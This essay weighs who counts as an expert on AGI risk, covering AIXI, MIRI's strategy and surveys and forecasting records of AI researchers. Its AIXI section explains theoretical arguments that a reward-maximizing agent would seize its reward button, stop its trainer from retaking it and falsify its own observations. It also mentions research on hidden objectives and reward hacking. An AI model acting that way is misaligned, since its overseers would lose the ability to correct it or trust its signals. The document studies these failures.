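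An impact expert's other two skills, predicting AGI's effects on society and choosing useful actions, are even harder to check. AGI's effects on society will happen once, and by then it will be too late to choose better forecasters. We couldn't tell who was right about an action even after seeing the outcome, because we would never see what would have happened without the action. We can therefore use Ericsson's standard to identify people who are good at parts of the job, but not to certify anyone as an AGI impact expert in Muehlhauser's full sense, at least not before AGI arrives.

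### Reading AIXI's equations

Friendly AI experts should be easier to identify, because they must produce new mathematics, which other mathematicians can check. They must also turn philosophical ideas into formal ones. Muehlhauser's examples include Claude Shannon's work on information and Andrei Kolmogorov's on complexity. Kolmogorov measured the complexity of a string of symbols by the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million repetitions of "01" are simple because a very short program can print them, while a million random digits are complex because the program has to contain more or less the whole list.

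The skill Muehlhauser describes at greatest length is seeing what a piece of mathematics would do in the real world. His example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent. Nobody can build AIXI itself, because no computer could carry out its calculation. But Hutter (2012) reports in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* that an approximation learned tic-tac-toe, Pacman and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules.

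At each step AIXI takes an action and receives an observation, which includes a reward between 0 and 1. It chooses the action as follows:

1. It considers every computer program that could be producing its observations, and discards those that conflict with what it has seen so far.
2. It gives each remaining program a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, so a program 10 bits longer gets about a thousandth of the weight.
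3. For each possible action, it works out the future rewards that each program predicts, assuming it will go on choosing well, and takes the weighted average.
4. It takes the action with the highest average, observes the result and starts again.

Legg and Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in many environments, and they turned that definition into a formal score. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that no agent can score higher than AIXI.

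Eliezer Yudkowsky saw two problems in AIXI's equations. The first is that AIXI would try to take control of its reward channel, because the equations add up rewards but don't include what the rewards are for. Suppose a trainer presses a button to reward an AIXI-controlled robot for cleaning, and the robot gets an average of 0.6 per step. If it learns that it can hold the button down itself and expect 1 per step, it takes the button to get the higher total, and it has a reason to stop the trainer from taking it back.

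The second problem is that AIXI treats itself as outside the world. Its equations separate the agent from a program representing the world, and only actions and observations pass between them. None of the programs it considers includes AIXI's own calculation. It could learn that a falling anvil crushes whatever is underneath, but in every future it considers, it is still there choosing actions. It might therefore drop an anvil on its own head. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a related failure, in which AIXI cannot correctly represent a world that contains another AIXI. This is because AIXI considers only worlds that are computable in a certain sense, and AIXI is not computable in that sense.

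Yudkowsky made these points informally. Dixon-Luinenburg (2020) traces his argument about the reward channel to an old mailing-list post, and Muehlhauser says Yudkowsky never wrote up a technical demonstration of either problem. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau independently produced the technical demonstrations.

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), imagine a "delusion box", any device that lets an agent rewrite its observations before it receives them. Let P be the probability the agent gives to having such a box, and r the average reward it expects if it has the box and does not use it. Trying the box is worth at least P, because a working box gives a reward of 1 at every step. Leaving it alone is worth at most P × r + (1 − P), which assumes a perfect reward if there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r), if not before.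 That threshold is about 67% when r is 0.5 and 91% when r is 0.9.

They also reached results beyond Yudkowsky's remark. An agent that pursues a fixed goal and one that tries to predict its observations would both use the box, but an ideal agent that seeks knowledge would not use it consistently, because it learns nothing about the world from false observations. In a simple case where the world can also overwrite the agent's code, the ideal reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like an agent designed only to survive, because it can give itself full reward for as long as its code stays intact.

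Ring and Orseau call most of these results "statements" with "arguments", and reserve "theorems" and "proofs" for more rigorous work. They put the agent's code inside the world, but an infinitely fast device outside the world runs it, so they only partly remove the boundary. Still, others have built on the result about rewards. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* cites it as the reason AIXI cannot be made to do arbitrary tasks, and proposes a different design.

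The example shows that a person can find a serious flaw in a design by reading its equations, years before anyone could build it, but not that anyone does so reliably. Muehlhauser chose a success. To judge reliability, we would also need to know how often the same people saw flaws that did not exist or missed real ones.

### Whom MIRI should train

On 27 October 2013, Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky discussed these questions with three sympathetic critics. MIRI lists them as Holden Karnofsky, co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a computer science graduate student at Stanford; and Dario Amodei, a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford. Amodei is now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic.

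In Open Philanthropy's transcript *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Steinhardt doubts that mathematicians have the best skills for the work. Karnofsky thinks the problem is too hard for a small team that Yudkowsky trains himself. He wants the work to become an academic field on the scale of string theory, and would start by persuading people in Steinhardt's field that the danger is real. Muehlhauser replies that engaging academics is already a large part of his job, and that the disagreement may be only about which academics to approach. He also worries about working in public, because knowledge of how to make AGI safe could help someone else build it first.

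Yudkowsky doubts that academics would make progress on their own. He says people who propose Friendly AI designs rarely attack their own ideas as a computer security expert would. Karnofsky answers that newcomers say foolish things about any subject they don't take seriously, and that they would improve once the subject became a respectable field. Amodei objects that Yudkowsky's reasoning is circular. He asks for an example of Yudkowsky's special skill from outside Friendly AI, but Yudkowsky does not give one. Steinhardt suspects that Yudkowsky rates people's ability by whether they agree with things he considers settled.

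If Steinhardt is right, the field again relies on peer recognition to identify experts, which Muehlhauser adopted Ericsson's standard to avoid. In chess, the rules determine who won, whatever the masters think of one another. Mathematicians can check whether a proof is correct, but mathematics can't settle whether the theorem matters for safety. Yudkowsky makes the same point about the "Löbian obstacle", a problem MIRI was then working on, which concerns how an AI that reasons by formal proof could trust a modified version of itself. He valued the problem because it was precise enough for other people to work on, and accepted that it might never arise in a real AI. Success on such a problem is evidence of mathematical skill, but the problem might not be a representative task.

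In the same conversation, Yudkowsky says that neural networks had "lost", and Steinhardt answers that they were "the hottest thing around". The disagreement was partly about words, since Yudkowsky then distinguishes the older networks from newer ones with better theoretical foundations. But Steinhardt, drawing on his work in the field, gave the better indication of where AI was going.

Neural networks have since made the mathematical picture of a safety expert look dated. A large language model has billions of learned numbers and no short formula from which someone could work out its goals, as Yudkowsky did with AIXI. Much alignment research is therefore experimental. In 2025, for example, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to identify it. Three succeeded. The insight about rewards still holds, since models do sometimes find ways to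 score well without doing the task. Researchers now mostly rely on testing to learn whether a particular model will do this and how to stop it.

Such experiments fit Ericsson's standard fairly well, because several teams can attempt the same task and quickly learn who was right. A safety expert today may resemble a good experimenter or security tester more than the mathematician Muehlhauser described, though it is uncertain whether people who are good at finding planted flaws are also good at finding flaws that nobody planted.

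MIRI has also moved away from that view. In January 2024 it put policy work and public communication ahead of technical research because its leaders thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. It now needs people who can persuade governments and the public, a skill Muehlhauser did not require of either kind of expert in his post.

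## Whether to defer to AI researchers on risk

Someone who cannot evaluate the arguments about AGI may just want to know whom to believe, and AI researchers are the obvious candidates. Muehlhauser's experts post implies that they deserve less deference on this subject than people tend to give them. (Deference here means moving towards a group's opinion because the group holds it.) He did not set the argument out in steps, but a reconstruction might run as follows:

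1. A group merits special deference on a question only if its members answer questions of that kind reliably better than other people do.
2. What AGI will do to the world is a different question from how to build AI systems.
3. Most AI researchers do not know the debate about what AGI will do, and they have no record of answering such questions well.
4. Therefore, AI researchers' consensus about AGI's impact carries little special weight.

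The conclusion does not settle whether the consensus is true. It is also a reason to discount the researchers' views equally, whether they are alarmed or calm about the risk.

The first premise applies Ericsson's standard of expertise to opinions, and it is stricter than ordinary practice. Nobody has a record of forecasting the climate of 2100, but it is sensible to defer to climate scientists about it because the physics in their models has passed many tests on shorter timescales. Theories of AGI's impact have passed few comparable tests, so the stricter standard does little harm here. Under that standard, ignorance of the debate matters only as a reason to expect bad answers, and a person who has read nothing about AGI might still forecast well.

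### Muehlhauser turns the argument on himself

Muehlhauser's *Is my view contrarian?* (2014) applies this reasoning to his own belief that AGI's long-term impact would most likely be extremely bad. Müller and Bostrom had included the 100 most-cited AI authors in their poll. On average, the 29 who replied gave a 60% chance to a good or extremely good long-run impact and an 8% chance to an existential catastrophe. Muehlhauser had not yet seen the full paper, but he knew his view was "somewhat out of sync" with the respondents' views. He doubted they were the right people to ask, since most AI experts had given long-term impacts little thought.

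He was also wary of expert polls in general. At a 2011 conference on the foundations of quantum physics, none of the participants polled expected a useful quantum computer to take 50 to 100 years. At another such conference two years later, 21% did.

Muehlhauser then asks whether "AGI impact experts" would be a better group to poll, and finds that they have no standard credential. The most plausible candidates have only scholastic expertise, and no unusually good record of predicting AI outcomes, or even short-term events in politics and technology. In a footnote he counts himself among these candidates and admits that he has no such record either. So the argument leaves no group, including MIRI, that clearly merits deference.

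### What to do without experts

As an alternative, Nick Beckstead proposed starting from what a broad coalition of trustworthy people would believe if they had one's evidence and were trying to be accurate. The signs of trustworthiness must be ones that many people would accept, such as academic or business success, so that nobody can simply choose their friends. These people would often defer to specialists themselves, fully in physics and less so in economics. Muehlhauser adapted the idea as "mildly extrapolated elite opinion" and conceded that it might be even harder to use than expert consensus.

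The extrapolation is difficult because most respected people in 2014 had not studied the case for AI risk. Anyone using the method had to guess how those people would react to it. A person who finds the case convincing will tend to guess that sensible people would be convinced too.

In practice Muehlhauser looks for a fairly obvious and trustworthy group of experts. If there isn't one, he stays uncertain about how contrarian his view is and combines several models, or ways of estimating the answer. He left the details for a later post, but the result depends on how the estimates are combined. For example, if AI researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 5%, skilled forecasters at 0.4% and specialists in AI risk at 30% (all invented figures), the plain average is about 12%. Converting the probabilities to odds and taking the geometric mean, which gives very low estimates more influence,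 produces about 4%. Giving the specialists extra weight would raise either figure, but choosing the weights still requires deciding whom to trust.

### Do AI researchers know the debate?

Field tested the claim about ignorance by emailing 1,090 people, mostly authors at a leading machine learning conference, 111 of whom responded (about 10%). Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the idea that AI systems with different final goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. It is central to the case for AI risk, so the result supports Muehlhauser.

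The abstract makes the gap look larger because it gives 21% as the share who had heard of the term. In the body, 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. There, 63% knew at most the name, so the other 37% must have known at least a little about it.

Not knowing a term is also weaker evidence than it seems. In the same survey, 43% of respondents had at most heard of empirical risk minimization, a basic idea in machine learning theory. And 51% agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. Some of them evidently held the idea without knowing its name.

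Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement. People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, but the correlation was −0.30, so familiarity accounts for about 9% of the variation in answers. The correlation was −0.23, or about 5% of the variation, for the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated. These modest correlations could also arise because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, so they don't show that unfamiliarity causes skepticism.

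The survey also included a small experiment in which respondents read one of four short passages, chosen at random. Three were warnings about technology and one was an ordinary news article about AI. Respondents' opinions barely changed, and Field could not establish that the warnings had any effect. Five minutes of reading is a weak test, but the result doesn't support the idea that informing the skeptics would persuade them.

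Only ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship program under which Field ran the survey. They knew the safety terms better than the others but were slightly less familiar with machine learning. If AI researchers' ignorance of the risk debate is a reason to discount their views, this gap in machine learning knowledge is a reason to discount safety researchers' views too, at least on how current systems work.

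### Who forecasts AI better?

Forecasting records bear more directly on the first premise. In 2022, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved, and the two groups had been almost equally accurate overall, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

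They differed on AI. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to what actually happened.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (comprehension of long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

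Both groups thought all four results were unlikely, but the experts' probability for each was two to four times the superforecasters'. The combined evidence would favor the experts by about 65 to 1 if the results were independent, but the same improvement in language models lay behind all of them, so it may be fairer to count them as one surprise. The experts also included people who already studied existential risk, so the better forecasts can't be credited only to people who build AI.

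Someone who forecasts a mathematics score well may still forecast badly what AGI will do. The experts' median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, compared with 0.38% for the superforecasters. We can't use accuracy on the resolved questions to choose between these estimates, because the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks.

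Combining forecasts did help, since the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's. This gives some support to Muehlhauser's fallback, but the median did no better than a simple formula that extended the current trend.

A newer panel has also underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in April and May 2026, the median date for AGI was 2050 among the panel's experts and 2047 among its superforecasters, assuming AGI arrives this century. AGI here meant AI that outperforms top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor.

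Nobody can check those dates yet, but the panel also forecast a measure that changes quickly. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of software task that a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. At 80% reliability, the record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The experts' median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, and the superforecasters' was 3.5. Before the survey closed, METR measured an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours.

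Stronger models have followed. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results can be verified. The current record is hard to state exactly because METR warns, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives 26.7 hours at 80% reliability for 1 September, reconstructed from a different index. That figure would have to be more than seven times too high for the panel's forecast to be right.

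Naam argues that such figures greatly exaggerate what models can do in practice. By his comparison, the equivalent length for real work inside OpenAI and Google is roughly ten minutes. This is a good reason not to treat the benchmark as a measure of useful work, but the panel was forecasting results on the benchmark itself.

Specialists in forecasting AI have made similar mistakes. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reviewed in March the forecasts she had published in January. She had guessed that models would reach a time horizon of 24 hours at 50% reliability by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated a new model's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a very wide margin of error, and she concluded that her forecasts for software were much too conservative. She now works at METR and is as good a candidate for an AGI impact expert as anyone.

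### Objections to the argument

Muehlhauser noted that most scholars who specialize in arguments about God believed in God before they studied the arguments. A commenter on his 2014 post applied the same point to AI risk, arguing that people who do not think AGI is dangerous rarely make a career of studying the danger. The specialists' agreement is therefore weak evidence, the commenter said, and the larger community of AI researchers should not be ignored. Another commenter replied that parents teach religion to small children, whereas people must encounter some argument before they can believe in AI risk. A third mentioned *The Terminator*, apparently as an example of how people could come to believe in AI risk without an argument.

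The reply is right about childhood, but people who find the arguments unconvincing can still leave the field or never enter it. The tournament offers a better check, since its superforecasters had not chosen AI risk as a career. They spent months exchanging arguments with the experts, and the two groups still disagreed about extinction. This suggests that the specialists' confidence is partly due to selection, although superforecasters may have their own bias towards expecting little change.

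Selection also affects AI researchers, since someone who expects AGI to be a disaster has a reason not to work on it. Muehlhauser worried that people who study AGI would expect it too soon. But Scott Alexander pointed out in *AI Researchers On AI Risk* (Slate Star Codex, 2015) that Muehlhauser and Bostrom both gave later dates than the AI researchers in Müller and Bostrom's poll.

Another objection is that much of the risk question is technical. AI researchers should know more than philosophers about whether current methods can lead to AGI, or whether training can give a model a hidden goal. This is correct, and the best response is to defer to them on those parts alone. Suppose there is a 60% chance of AGI within some period, a 20% chance that it would then try to take control, and a 25% chance that people would fail to stop it. The risk is then 3%. If AI researchers persuade us that the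 first figure should be 90%, the risk rises to 4.5%. But the chance that people would fail to stop it depends on governments, companies and armies as well as on technology. If that chance could be anywhere from 5% to 50%, the risk could be anywhere from 0.6% to 6%, even if the chance of AGI stays at 60%.

Even on timing, AI researchers give inconsistent answers. In 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. In answer to separate questions, they gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, and the same chance that every occupation could be automated by 2116. The two questions aren't identical, but a machine that does every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every job, so the 69-year gap is hard to defend.

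The relevant experts may also be people who study humanity's long-term future, because a belief in AGI catastrophe conflicts with many other expectations about the next few centuries. Economists and historians should then be consulted alongside AI researchers. They could say how quickly past technologies spread or how often states have collapsed, but they have no better record of forecasting a century ahead than anyone else. Superforecasters are perhaps the best candidates, but they have been too cautious about AI.

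### Naming worried researchers, and checking their record

By 2015 journalists were reporting that famous outsiders such as Stephen Hawking feared AI but that AI researchers did not. Alexander answered with a list of prominent researchers who had expressed concern or expected drastic change, including Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Shane Legg, co-founder of DeepMind. The list also included David McAllester, who led the AAAI panel's discussion of long-term control and had called machines that design better versions of themselves an "incredibly dangerous scenario".

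The list refutes the claim that no real expert is worried. It doesn't show what most researchers thought, because Alexander chose people for their views. He also agreed with Muehlhauser that there was little sign most of them knew the technical work on risk. In a comment below the post, Alexander objected to people who dismiss AI researchers as biased and everyone else as ignorant, because that rules out trusting anyone. A reader replied that both groups could be untrustworthy, for different reasons. Muehlhauser had reached much the same position a year earlier, but he took it as a reason to be uncertain, not to dismiss the danger.

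Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, took the opposite approach to Alexander's in his 2022 post *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. He examined the past predictions of Yudkowsky, the most prominent person warning of AI catastrophe, and concluded that people should defer to Yudkowsky less than many do. One of his examples is Yudkowsky's early expectation that nanotechnology would probably destroy humanity by about 2010. Yudkowsky was about 20 when he made some of the predictions, and a list of failures cannot show how often he was right. But checking past predictions is Muehlhauser's own method, and it is fair to apply it to Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI.

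### When leading researchers warn of extinction

In 2013 the argument was mainly a reason not to be reassured by AI researchers' lack of concern. But in 2023 many of the field's best-known scientists signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern neural networks, are among the most prominent people warning of this risk. In that year's AI Impacts survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

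Anyone who used the argument to discount researchers' earlier calm must now discount some of this alarm. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for the same line of research, puts the risk at effectively zero. At least one of the three must be badly wrong, so eminence in AI is not enough to make someone reliable on this question.

Hinton's and Bengio's warnings are still some evidence of risk. Both spent decades building neural networks before they began to warn about them, so it is hard to argue that they entered the field because they already believed it was dangerous. They have also engaged with the debate, so the complaint about ignorance doesn't apply to them, though the one about track records still does.

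Some decisions do not require choosing between these experts. Eric Horvitz, who co-chaired the AAAI panel and doubted the more dramatic scenarios, told the American broadcaster NPR that the stakes justified some effort even if the chance was small. Research on AI safety is cheap enough to be worthwhile even if the superforecasters' figure of 0.38% is right. Halting the development of advanced AI would be far more expensive, so that decision could depend heavily on whether the true figure is 0.38% or 10%.
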